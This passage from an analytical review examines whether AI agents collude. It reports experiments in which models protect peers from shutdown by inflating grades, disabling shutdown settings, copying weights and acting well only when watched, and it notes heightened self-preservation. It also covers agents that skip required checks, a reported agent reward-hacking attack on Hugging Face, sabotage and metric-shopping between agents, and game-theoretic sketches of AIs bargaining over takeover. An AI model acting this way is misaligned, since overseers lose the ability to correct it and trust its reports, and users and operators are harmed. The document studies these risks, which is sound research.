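Hammond and colleagues respond by proposing limits on where AIs may make commitments and of what kinds, with humans able to intervene when the stakes are high. They also favour reputation systems and shared norms, which seem harder to use for threats, though they admit that nobody can fully separate the good uses from the bad. The tradeoff is especially uncomfortable for rival states. Two defence systems that couldn't trust each other's promises would be less likely to form a coalition like the one in *Colossus*, but they might also be less able to back out of a crisis.

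Yudkowsky's argument implies a different objection, that failures to cooperate are a weakness of limited minds and superintelligences would find a way to share the gains. The paper answers that more capable agents may also face more complex problems, just as adults can stop children from fighting but still have conflicts of their own.

### The factual questions in dispute

The four views differ partly on which harms matter most and partly on how AI systems behave. Five questions are central.

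1. **Does greater capability make AIs better able to rely on each other?** Yudkowsky thinks that above some level they could verify each other's commitments. Hammond and colleagues think that hidden information and a lack of trust could still defeat them. For Drexler, the answer depends heavily on what designers let the systems know and do.
2. **Do different AIs make independent decisions?** Drexler's checks are much weaker if systems from different developers tend to make the same choices, whether because of similar training or because they can predict each other.
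3. **Do AIs need goals of their own to collude?** Yudkowsky's argument starts from goals that operators never intended. On the commercial view, an instruction to maximise profit may be enough. An AI might also help another out of something like loyalty, which none of the four views requires.
4. **Can overseers control what AIs communicate?** Drexler's proposal needs this to be possible at least inside one organisation. In a market it may not help much, because the agents can respond to public prices.
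5. **When agents with different owners meet, do they cooperate too much or too little?** The commercial view fears too much cooperation and Hammond and colleagues often fear too little. Both could be right, since three sellers who meet every day have very different incentives from two states in a crisis that may happen only once.

Researchers can study the last four questions with existing agents. The first is harder to settle because Yudkowsky's claim is about more capable systems.

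## Whether AI systems take one another's side

An AI could have several reasons to help another AI against the wishes of the people in charge. It might be loyal, meaning it puts some value on what happens to other AIs. It might be seeking a reward that it gets only if the other AI also does well. Or it might be following cues in its instructions and surroundings that suggest it should help.

These explanations imply different behavior toward rivals. An AI loyal to other AIs might side with a competitor's AI it had never dealt with. A reward-seeking AI would do so only where both stand to gain, as two sellers do from high prices, and it should stop when the reward stops. An AI that follows cues could go either way, depending on how someone words the task. Experimenters can partly separate the three explanations by varying the other party's identity, the reward, and the wording one at a time.

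### Protecting another model from shutdown

Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, ran the most direct test of loyalty between AI systems. They had eight models each play a "critic" at a fictional AI company: two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5), two from Google (Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash), OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the Chinese models DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7. The critic was given a routine task, and if it did the task properly, the company would shut down another AI, the peer. Nobody asked the critic to prevent the shutdown.

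In the first of six scenarios, the critic summarises and grades the peer's accounts for a year. The accounts show steady losses, which call for the lowest grade, and a peer with that grade is shut down. In the second, the critic marks 20 of the peer's answers, which fall short of the pass mark by design. One variant of the marking task gives the critic access to the setting that controls the shutdown. Another tests whether the critic behaves differently when it believes humans are watching. In the last two scenarios, the critic is clearing out a server that holds the peer's weights, and the weights would be lost if it followed its instructions.

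The critic can protect the peer by inflating its grade, disabling its shutdown, behaving well only when observed, or copying the peer's weights to another server. All eight models did at least some of this. The critic also reads a summary of its past work with the peer, which includes a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 for a good partner, 5.2 for a mixed one and 2.1 for a bad one. The models did more to protect peers with good records, but there was still some protection for peers that scored 2.1.

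Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a good peer in 99.7 per cent of trials, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97 per cent. These were the highest rates, and behaviour varied a good deal between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse the task openly, calling the shutdown unethical, arguing that the peer deserved an appeal, and sometimes trying to talk the user out of it. An open refusal still gets in the operator's way, but the operator knows about it and can give the job to something else.

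Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that her team doesn't know why the models do this. Possible explanations include role-play, patterns in the training data, safety training that made the models' idea of harm too broad, and a real preference for keeping other models alive. Direct instructions don't explain it. Researchers at Google DeepMind had found that models in earlier tests schemed to save themselves mostly when the prompt stressed how important their goal was, and Song says her prompts contained no such emphasis.

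Subtler cues could still affect the models' behavior. Placing a file about a trusted partner next to a decision that will shut the partner down looks like a setup in a story. The fictional company also shares the name OpenBrain with the company in *AI 2027*, and a model that had seen that story in training might take the name as a cue. Song's team partly addressed this by running the weight-copying scenarios in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, real tools that companies use to build agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still often copied the weights. But the peer and its predicament were still fictional.

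The presence of a peer also changes how models treat their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 1 per cent of trials when alone and in 31 per cent when it knew of a peer. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes a separate experiment on four models, in which the rate rose from 1 to 43 per cent for GPT-4o and from 2 to 83 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Sympathy for the peer is one explanation, and Gemini 3 Flash did reason in the Berkeley tests that its peer would "lose its partner". Another possibility is that mentioning a second AI makes a dull administrative task read like a dramatic story about AIs, and the models respond to that.

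Both agents in these scenarios work for the same company. The three conditions vary the peer's record but not the peer's developer, so comparing them can't show whether a model would do as much for a competitor's model.

### People get much the same protection

Another group repeated the central tests later in 2026 with five of the eight models, using 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and working history. In most scenarios the models again gave more protection to peers with better records, but how closely the rates matched the original ones varied by model. Those for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points, while some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original researchers had also rerun Gemini 3 Flash in their own unchanged setup and could not reproduce their published figures, perhaps because Google had changed the model without renaming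 it. The 99.7 per cent figure therefore applies only to one model at one time.

The group then replaced the peer with a human employee who would lose their job over a low score, and kept the working history the same. Across the four models they tested, they found no significant difference in how strongly the models protected humans and AIs. The models had noticed the switch, since a separate model that read the critics' reports identified the subject as a person in nearly every run.

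This is evidence against AI solidarity, because if models protected their peers for being AIs, the human employee should have received less help. Models are better described as reluctant to pass a judgement that ruins a colleague they have worked well with, much as a manager may be too kind in a friend's appraisal. The test can't rule out a modest preference for AIs, because with 50 runs on each side, two rates near 50 per cent have to differ by roughly 20 percentage points before the difference can be distinguished from chance. It also doesn't show what a model would do if protecting an AI meant harming a person, which is the case that matters in *Colossus*.

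Other results from the replication make a single stable motive less likely. In the Qwen3.5 family, which runs from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters, larger models generally protected their peers less, though not at every step. When the models had more room to reason, protection rose in Gemini 3 Flash and fell in Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2. Misunderstanding isn't the answer either, at least for Kimi K2.5. In 99 per cent of the transcripts where it misbehaved, its reasoning registered the conflict with its instructions and offered a justification. (An older, smaller model did the classifying, so the exact figure deserves some caution.)

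An AI that is too lenient with everybody is still a poor check on another AI. The risk is somewhat lower between AIs with rival owners, because a competitor's AI usually arrives with no shared history or a bad one, and an AI that protects people as readily as machines also has its own operator's staff to protect. The risk would be higher between agents that trade successfully every day, because they would build up a good history.

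### Accepting an unfair advantage

Zeng and Rudzicz, whose bluffing game illustrated the definition of collusion, tested a motive closer to self-interest. In a four-player game, they offered a model a secret tool to share with one partner of its choice. The tool was either a private message channel or a stream of strategic hints for the pair. In the standard offer, they told the model that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players. The model could refuse without penalty, and the tool became active only if the chosen partner also agreed.

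Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98 per cent of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every offer. GPT-4.1 often acknowledged the unfairness and cited the strategic benefit as its reason for going ahead.

The models readily chose partners from other developers. GPT-4.1 chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 97 per cent of the hint offers it accepted, DeepSeek-R1 did so in 95 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose GPT-4.1 in 99 per cent. The experimenters shuffled the list of candidates, so its order can't explain such lopsided choices. But these four models seem to have formed one group, in which every possible partner came from another company. The results therefore show that models will choose a partner from another developer, but not whether they would prefer a model from their own developer if one were available. Claude refused all invitations, so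 only 3 per cent of GPT-4.1's hint offers led to a working alliance.

Reward partly explains why the models accepted these tools. When the researchers removed the instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1 took the hints 14 per cent of the time instead of always, and DeepSeek-R1 took them 24 per cent of the time. But GPT-4.1 accepted the private channel every time, Gemini 2.5 Flash still accepted both tools, and none of the eight open-weight models changed its acceptance rate. The game still had winners and scores, so removing the instruction may only have weakened the incentive.

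The wording of the offer made a larger difference. The neutral version still described the tool as private and exclusive, but left out the statements about unfairness and working against others. Another version included ethical concerns about using the tool.

| Acceptance of the private channel | Described as unfair | Neutral wording | Ethical concerns raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
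| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 100% | 3% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also accepted the hints about half the time under neutral wording, so its earlier refusals are weaker evidence of principle than they look. That evidence is weakened further because it had also refused two fair tools that every player would have received. Qwen2.5-72B accepted the fair tools and refused the unfair ones, as would be expected from a model concerned with fairness. The two models accepted harmless tools in the same neutral wording no more than 37 per cent of the time, so the wording didn't simply make them agreeable.

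Agreeing to a private channel is less damning when nobody has said that the other players would object, and many games allow private talk. Zeng and Rudzicz answer that someone trying to recruit an agent into a conspiracy has no reason to call it unfair. I think this is a sound warning about tests, because a developer who checks only whether a model refuses openly unfair offers will learn little about how it responds to offers that conceal their purpose. The responses of newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also depend on how the offer is worded.

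The evidence about what happens after acceptance is much thinner. Only four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters played the full games, and they are small and old by current standards. With a private channel, the colluding pair challenged other players' claims 31 per cent of the time, down from 98, and their average score rose from about 10 points a game to 32. Roughly three quarters of their messages included a promise not to challenge each other, a pact the models worked out themselves. The hints are less informative here because they told the pair to protect each other, so models that did so were following instructions.

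### Agreeing not to check

In *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026), Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang paired agents for ten rounds of routine work, such as testing code or extracting data, without offering them a secret tool. After each round, each agent accepted or rejected the other's work. The rule was to accept only after reading the other's complete work log. But the agents could exchange at most about 1,000 characters a round, and the logs averaged 5,289, according to *Im dłużej i częściej agenty AI ze sobą kooperują*, a report on the study in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. An agent that followed the rule therefore had to reject the work every time.

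The reward encourages agents to break the rule, because both receive 10 points for each correct verdict, whether or not anyone read the log. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) calculate the incentive in *PROVE*, a follow-up in the same environment. If the partner's work is correct with probability *p*, accepting it blindly earns 10*p* points on average, and rejecting it, as the rule requires, earns 10(1 − *p*). The model they studied gets about 87 per cent of its tasks right, so accepting earns 8.7 points on average and rejecting earns 1.3. The more competent the partner, the more points an agent loses by following the rule.

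Across ten models, the pairs accepted each other's work without the log at least once in 94 per cent of the ten-round runs, and in 66 per cent of all rounds. They never did so in the first round. An agent rejects the work, learns that its verdict was wrong, and after this has happened a few times writes itself a private note that relaxes the rule. The rates differ widely between models. On the ten task sequences that Luo and colleagues rescored, Gemma 4 31B colluded in 14 per cent of rounds and Claude Opus 4.6 in 82 per cent.

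Rzeczpospolita lists three routes to this result. Gemini 3.7 Flash usually negotiated openly and proposed that both agents accept, which is explicit collusion. With GPT-5.6 Luna, one agent most often gave in first and the other followed after seeing it rewarded. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.6 mostly reached the same conclusion in parallel without discussing it. The operator still loses the check it asked for, even though that last pattern is hard to call a conspiracy and the rule was impossible to satisfy. In a run by Luo and colleagues with Qwen3.6-27B, about one verdict in ten let faulty work through.

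One variation of the experiment doesn't fit the pattern of plain reward-seeking seen so far. When the researchers rewarded the agents simply for accepting, collusion by Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 72 per cent to zero, Rzeczpospolita reports. An agent seeking only points should have accepted even more often. The newspaper suggests that the model broke the rule only when it could justify doing so as serving accuracy. The model may instead have treated a reward for pressing "accept" as a test of honesty. The result is for a single model and would be worth repeating.

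*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) provides a sharper test of both loyalty and reward. Cahyono saved the histories of 45 pairs of agents once they had twice accepted each other's work without reading it, then resumed each history with one thing changed. When he told the agents that the reward had stopped, the pairs still colluded in 56 per cent of rounds with GPT-6 Luna, 100 per cent with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 97 per cent with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Pairs that had never had a reward didn't collude, and neither did pairs whose memories he wiped. Collusion seems to start with the reward and continue because the agents remember past rounds.

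The habit of accepting unread work has little to do with who the partner is. Cahyono replaced one member of each GPT-6 Luna pair with a fresh agent and told the remaining agent about the change. The remaining agents accepted unread work from the new partner in 106 of 146 verdicts, compared with 107 of 146 when he didn't tell them, and none of their explanations mentioned the replacement. In another variation, he let agents see the full logs and planted faults in one agent's work. The colluders reviewing that work accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases. They had accepted unread work because they had learned that a summary was good enough, and not out of loyalty to a partner.

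Cahyono also brought in newcomers from other developers. The newcomer always began by rejecting, but while the reward continued, collusion returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs. This is a problem for Drexler's hope that different systems will decide independently, since the same incentive led different models to collude. But both agents worked for one operator and earned a joint reward, so this isn't evidence of collusion between rivals. Cahyono also kept only pairs that had colluded within ten rewarded rounds, so collusion may be less persistent in pairs generally.

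### The message board used by OpenAI's agents

The best documented case outside the laboratory is the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were taking a test of hacking skills and were supposed to be isolated from one another. The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI.

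In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days on a joint project to make the automatic scorer accept it. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them went on to take part in the attack, according to UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a summary from an Argentine university. (Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) speaks of "thousands" of agents, which is well above the investigators' count.)

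The incident can be explained without loyalty. The agents faced the same scorer, and some of the tasks were impossible to solve honestly, so a trick that worked for one was useful to all. Luo and colleagues note that OpenAI's list of causes includes reward hacking, which means getting the score without doing the task. OpenAI also lists agents adopting goals from one another. That is closer to following context than to loyalty, because an agent that reads hundreds of posts about a shared project may come to treat the project as its job. But an agent strongly attached to its peers would presumably do the same things, so the incident doesn't rule out loyalty.

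Roughly 500 agents stayed out of the attack. A comment on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* quotes the reasoning of one that recognised another agent's uploads as malicious and decided not to participate. It would be useful to know how many of the others stayed out for the same reason and how many simply never got round to joining. Another commenter complains that OpenAI set very restrictive terms for the investigators' access. The investigators also had only six days to read 70,000 messages.

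The incident proves that agents can organise on a large scale without a human telling them to. That had been speculation, and the experiments above couldn't have shown it because they used only two or four agents at a time. But the agents in the incident had the same owner and a common aim, and none of them had to betray its own operator to help a competitor's agent. The other company involved, Hugging Face, was the victim.

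A comparable case between rivals would involve two agents with different operators, each giving up something its operator wanted in exchange for something from the other. An investigator would probably need both companies' logs to establish it. Contact alone wouldn't be collusion. If an agent broke out of its test environment and asked another company's chatbot a question, it would have found a channel to a system with a different owner, which is one of the conditions for a coalition like the one in *Colossus*. But the chatbot may answer as it would answer any customer, with no idea who is asking and nothing to gain. It would be colluding only if it worked against its own operator to help. A lasting arrangement would also require each side to have some reason to expect the other to keep its part of the deal.

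## Whether AIs with rival owners can make agreements that hold

Suppose the AI agents of two competing shops have found each other and worked out that both shops would earn more if both charged a high price. No court will enforce a secret deal between them, and each shop would earn more this month if its agent broke the deal. The deal could still hold if each agent has enough future business to lose, or if each can check in advance what the other will do.

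### What repeated dealing can do

Suppose each seller earns 10 a month while both keep their prices high. A seller that undercuts the other earns 18 for one month. The other then cuts its own price permanently, and both earn 4 a month. Compared with keeping its price high, the seller that cheated gains 8 in the first month and loses 6 in every later month.

Whether this is worth it depends on the *discount factor*, δ, a number between 0 and 1 for how much next month's money counts against this month's. If δ is 0.9, then 10 next month is worth 9 today, and 10 the month after is worth 8.1. An income of 10 a month is worth 10 + 10δ + 10δ² and so on, which adds up to 10/(1 − δ). Undercutting is worth 18 now and 4 in each later month, or 18 + 4δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the high price pays if

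10/(1 − δ) ≥ 18 + 4δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 10 ≥ 18 − 14δ, so δ must be at least 8/14, or about 0.57.

Whether sellers meet this condition depends on how much they value future money and on the chance that the arrangement ends for some reason other than cheating, for example because an operator replaces its agent. Most companies value next month's money almost as much as this month's, but if the chance of ending is 50 per cent a month, δ can't be above 0.5, and cheating is more profitable. Slow detection also makes collusion harder. If the other seller takes two months to notice a price cut, the cheat earns 18 in both months and the threshold rises to about 0.76. A known end date is a bigger obstacle. Neither seller has anything to lose by cutting its price in the last month, so both expect a cut then whatever they do the month before. That removes the reason to hold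 the price in that month too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month, back to the first.

Meeting the condition means only that a high price can last. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that how players reach a cooperative outcome needs a separate explanation.

Repeated dealings help much less with the bargains that Yudkowsky and *AI 2027* describe. An AI that has taken over the world may never need its partner again, so the partner would want to check beforehand that the AI will keep its promise.

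### Programs that read each other's code

Game theorists have studied an extreme version of such checking, in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other program's code before it acts. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs in which neither player would gain by submitting a different one. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) traces the idea to a 1988 paper by Howard. Moshe Tennenholtz developed the idea formally in 2004.

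In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, both sellers earn 3 if they keep their prices high and 1 if they both cut, while a lone cutter earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Now each seller submits a program that keeps its price high if the other's code is identical to its own, and cuts otherwise. If both submit this program, they earn 3 each. If one switches to any other program, its rival's program cuts, and the seller that switched earns at most 1. Neither has a reason to switch, so the agreement holds even in a single round, without any threat of future punishment.

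The scheme works only if the programs' texts match exactly. A renamed variable or an extra space makes both programs cut their prices, even if they would otherwise behave identically. Two rival companies would therefore have to agree on every character of the code.

LaVictoire announced a sturdier version in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. He had developed it with Mihaly Barasz, Yudkowsky and three others, and it appeared in 2014. A program of this kind searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects only if it finds none. It doesn't matter how the other side wrote its code, and nobody can exploit the program as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

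Two such programs will cooperate with each other if they search through long enough proofs, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. If the statement "both programs cooperate" has a proof, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes the statement true. Löb's theorem says that a system able to prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. So the proof exists, and both programs find it.

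*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) replaces the proof with a simulation. Its program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5 per cent. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until a program cooperates outright, after 20 programs on average, and the others copy it. Without the 5 per cent chance, the simulations would never end. Against a program that always cuts its price, Oesterheld's program keeps its price high only 5 per cent of the time, so the cutter earns 1.2 on average instead of 3. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* notes that long chains can be slow.

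The two sides don't need to choose the same method. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), Oesterheld shows that his program and the proof-based ones cooperate with each other.

AIs that can read each other's code must still agree on how to divide the gains. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) restates a general result that programs can sustain any feasible outcome in which each player gets at least what it could secure alone. A lopsided split can therefore be as stable as an equal one, and two parties who insist on different splits may end up with no deal.

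### Why neural networks don't fit the theory

A language model's weights are billions of numbers that contain no explicit rule for what the model will do when a rival raises its price. Its behaviour also depends on its instructions, memory and tools. Someone with the weights and all of these could simulate the agent, but present methods are far from able to prove how a network of that size will behave. A company is also unlikely to give all this to a competitor, which would still have to confirm that it belongs to the agent it is dealing with.

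Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that have only partial information about each other. They proved that if each player can change what its program does without changing what the other player sees, the stable outcomes are the same as if nobody could see anything. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, that means both players defect. Testing an agent is therefore reassuring only if the agent can't tell the tests from real dealings. Otherwise, a company could let a rival try out its agent on a thousand pricing problems, and the agent could keep its price high in all of them and cut it in the real market.

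They also ran simulations with eight simple programs, each of which received a signal about which of the eight it was facing. Programs that earned more became more common over time. Cooperation appeared suddenly once the signal was informative enough. When programs needed 80 per cent confidence to cooperate, every population ended up defecting if the signal removed 47 per cent of their uncertainty, and every population cooperated at 48 per cent. When they needed only 50 per cent confidence, the signal had to remove just 7 to 14 per cent of the uncertainty, and when they needed certainty, it had to remove all of it. The sharp threshold depends partly on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption, very informative signals still lead to full cooperation, but there is no single threshold. The researchers accept that these toy programs are very different from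 language models.

A trusted certificate could also provide partial information. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) discusses systems that would tie an agent to a legal identity and certify facts about it, such as which tools it can use. Certificates like these would help honest agents trade, but one that certified an agent's pricing rule could also help a cartel.

### Language models in games with visible programs

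Agents could avoid the problem of unreadable weights by writing a short program and letting it act for them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models understand such programs. They asked models whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which averaged 76 lines of code, would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time after the researchers removed the comments and the strategies' names, and 84 per cent of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a random string.

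They then had agents running on the Chinese model Kimi K2 write programs that played each other and could read each other's code as they ran. After every ten-round match, each agent saw the results and the opponent's program, and wrote a new one. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs relied on reading code mainly in the first match. After that, the agents mostly switched to simple rules like tit for tat, which respond to the opponent's earlier moves. Repetition therefore seems to explain most of the later cooperation, and program equilibrium seems to explain very little of it.

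The researchers also told some agents to mislead their opponents when that would help them. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, one of these agents planned a decoy function that looked like a simple rule, and it asked for the real calculation to be given harmless-sounding names. Visible code can still deceive a reader, although the deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents.

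Another experiment came closer to Tennenholtz's matching programs. Two agents running on DeepSeek-V3 each wrote a program that was meant to cooperate if the opponent's code looked similar enough to its own. The agents didn't consult each other, yet their programs cooperated in 85.5 per cent of moves. But the instructions had suggested cooperating at first and falling back on tit for tat, so it isn't clear how much the similarity check contributed. The results would also be more relevant to rivals if models from different developers had written the programs.

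### Copies of the same model

Two agents that run on the same model might also cooperate without showing each other any code, because each expects the other to choose as it does. Neither has to be certain of this. If *p* is the probability that the other agent makes the same choice in the prisoner's dilemma, keeping the price high earns 3*p* on average, and cutting it earns *p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 − 4*p*. Keeping the price high is better if *p* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

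Under standard game theory, this reasoning fails because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's, and an agent earns more by cutting its price whatever the other does. An agent that accepted this view would cut its price, and so would its copy. The argument for coordination works only for agents that treat their own choice as evidence of what the other will choose.

There is good evidence that copies of a model behave alike. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that started building a game at the same time, 18 of which named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, Anthropic asked agents to make something impressive, and more than half chose one of two kinds of program.

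Agents that behave alike can still fail to cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's agents could talk to each other, but they all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which badly reduced their rewards. Rival shops' agents would also have different instructions and histories, and Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more than those in its experiments.

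### Objections to bargains between superhuman AIs

More capable AIs could presumably predict each other better, but in the forum post *AI-2027 Response*, Gatlen doubts that this would be enough for the deal between Agent-5 and DeepCent-2. Gatlen gives several probabilities but describes them as intuitive, and admits to having limited knowledge of verifiable contracts.

If AI progress is fast, a lead of a few months could make one AI much more capable than its rival. The stronger AI might then be able to cheat on an agreement without the weaker one noticing, or might see no need to share.

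Gatlen replies that the weaker AI could still do a lot of damage. DeepCent-2 might persuade China to bomb American datacentres, or persuade people everywhere that both AIs should be shut down. Gatlen thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that DeepCent-2 has enough influence to make a deal worthwhile, if negotiating had no downsides. This gives Agent-5 a reason to offer a deal, but a reason to keep it only while DeepCent-2 can still hurt it.

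DeepCent-2 couldn't verify the promises made to it, and would have to trust a successor that a much cleverer AI had helped to design. Gatlen compares this to the used-car market, where buyers who can't recognise a bad car will pay less for every car. DeepCent-2 might demand a larger share to make up for the risk, and Agent-5 might refuse.

Yudkowsky replies that sufficiently intelligent AIs could reason about each other's code. The proof-based programs show that this is possible in principle, but Duclaux and colleagues found a case where it may fail even when all the code is visible. One program searches for a certain proof and will cooperate unless it finds one. The search fails, so the program cooperates. To confirm this in advance, the other program has to prove that the search will fail, and nobody knows whether such a proof can be short enough for it to find. An AI with fewer resources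 than its partner might have similar trouble recognising a sincere promise.

A joint successor would need to combine the goals of both AIs, and Gatlen thinks a model's values are too bound up with the rest of the network to extract easily. Gatlen gives a 90 per cent chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract and transplant its own values with over 99 per cent accuracy. By then, the humans might have become suspicious or another AI might have overtaken both.

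The AIs could avoid this by dividing resources and keeping their own goals. Gatlen suggests a lottery. Suppose a fight would have a 50 per cent chance of destroying both AIs, a 40 per cent chance of Agent-5 winning and a 10 per cent chance of DeepCent-2 winning. They could instead hold a lottery that gives Agent-5 an 80 per cent chance of taking control and DeepCent-2 a 20 per cent chance, and delete the loser. This would double each AI's chance of winning.

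The lack of an enforcer is the hardest objection to answer, as the lottery shows. If DeepCent-2 loses the draw, it gets nothing by accepting deletion, but it still has a 10 per cent chance of winning if it fights. Someone has to make it accept the result, and Gatlen points out that no third party is powerful enough to do so.

Human businesses often make agreements hold by using commitments that depend on what the other side does. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the examples of legal contracts and of shops that promise to match any competitor's price. A price-matching promise can keep prices high, because rivals know that cutting their prices won't win them any customers. Courts and customers hold the shop to its promise, but they wouldn't enforce a secret deal between AIs.

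A better reply is that the AIs could carry out the deal in small steps. An AI that cheated at any step would gain little and put the rest of the deal at risk, just as a seller that undercuts its rival gives up later profits. The gradual replacement of chips in *AI 2027* works this way. The last steps are less of a problem than the last month was for the sellers, because by then the joint successor controls nearly everything and can enforce the agreement itself. But the AIs would still have the problem of building a successor they both trust. These objections make a successful bargain less likely than the scenarios suggest, but none shows that it is impossible.

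### What agents did with incompatible instructions

Anthropic's August 2026 study tested what current agents do when their instructions conflict. In each run, three copies of one Claude model had to rewrite a program on a shared server, one in Rust, one in Go and one in TypeScript. None of them knew about the others at first. Anthropic watched them for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times for each model.

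The agents soon concluded that someone was sabotaging their work, and they fought back. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's. Some runs ended when one agent locked the others out, and some when all but one gave up. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never reached a settlement.

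With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, but in some of these runs an agent had first locked the others out and later reversed the lockout. Anthropic concludes that more capable models don't necessarily coordinate better and may use force sooner.

In many of the successful truces, the agents recognised that their instructions conflicted, apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 runs, they instead held a tournament to compare how well the program ran in each language. The Rust agent proposed measures that looked neutral but that it expected Rust to win, and reminded itself in its reasoning to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the other two agents gave up their users' tasks.

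*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the study, notes that this settlement dropped two of the three users' requests. The server could run only one version, so at least two users were going to be disappointed. But when the agents asked for help, people could decide whose request to drop, whereas in the tournament the agents decided for them. The Rust agent had also tilted the contest, which benefited its own user. This comes close to collusion against the other two users, although the losing agents seem to have been outmanoeuvred rather than bribed.

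The agreement in the tournament held without outside enforcement or any reading of code. This is some evidence that AIs can keep agreements without an enforcer, but it is weak because the losing agents were giving up somebody else's project and had little of their own at stake. Four hours is also too short to show whether the agreement would have lasted.

The commentary adds that the researchers deliberately created the conflict and gave the agents full control of the server, so the results can't show how often such fights happen in ordinary use. All the agents were also copies of one developer's model. An agent that treats another copy of Claude as a colleague might be less willing to trust or give way to an agent that works for a competitor.

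## Whether competitors' AI agents raise prices together

Researchers have measured price collusion better than any other form of collusion between AI systems, because prices are easy to record and economists can calculate what they would be if the sellers competed. The agents in pricing experiments also act for different sellers, unlike most of the agents described so far.

### A market with two sellers

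Many of the experiments use the same small market. Two sellers offer similar products that each cost 1 to make. In every round, both agents set a price at the same time, and a formula works out how many customers each seller gets. The agents then see both prices and their own sales and profit, but never the formula. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, took this market from earlier work on simpler programs. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, the first one sells

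q₁ = 100 · e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1).

The 1 at the end stands for the customers' option of buying nothing. The competitive price is 1.47, which is above cost because some customers prefer one of the products and will pay a little extra for it. The *monopoly price*, which a single owner of both sellers would charge, is 1.92. The formula gives these results:

| | Profit per round | Customers who buy, out of 100 |
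|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22 each | 94 |
| Both charge 1.92 | 34 each | 73 |
| One charges 1.66, the other 1.92 | 41 and 20 | 84 |

So undercutting the monopoly price pays in a single round, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

Economists often put prices on a scale where the competitive price is 0 and the monopoly price is 1. A price of 1.70 becomes about 0.5 on this scale. Some papers instead report percentages above the competitive price, which can make a large effect look small. Here the monopoly price is only 31 per cent above the competitive one, so a 22 per cent rise covers almost three quarters of the gap.

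### Learning programs and petrol stations

In 2020, Emilio Calvano and three co-authors tested pricing programs in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, which estimates how much each price will eventually earn and updates the estimate after every round. They learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. Fish and colleagues describe their strategies as resembling a system of rewards and punishments, in which a price cut leads to lower prices that gradually rise again over several rounds. The programs still colluded when costs differed, demand changed randomly or the number of sellers changed, but collusion weakened when they gave less weight to future profit.

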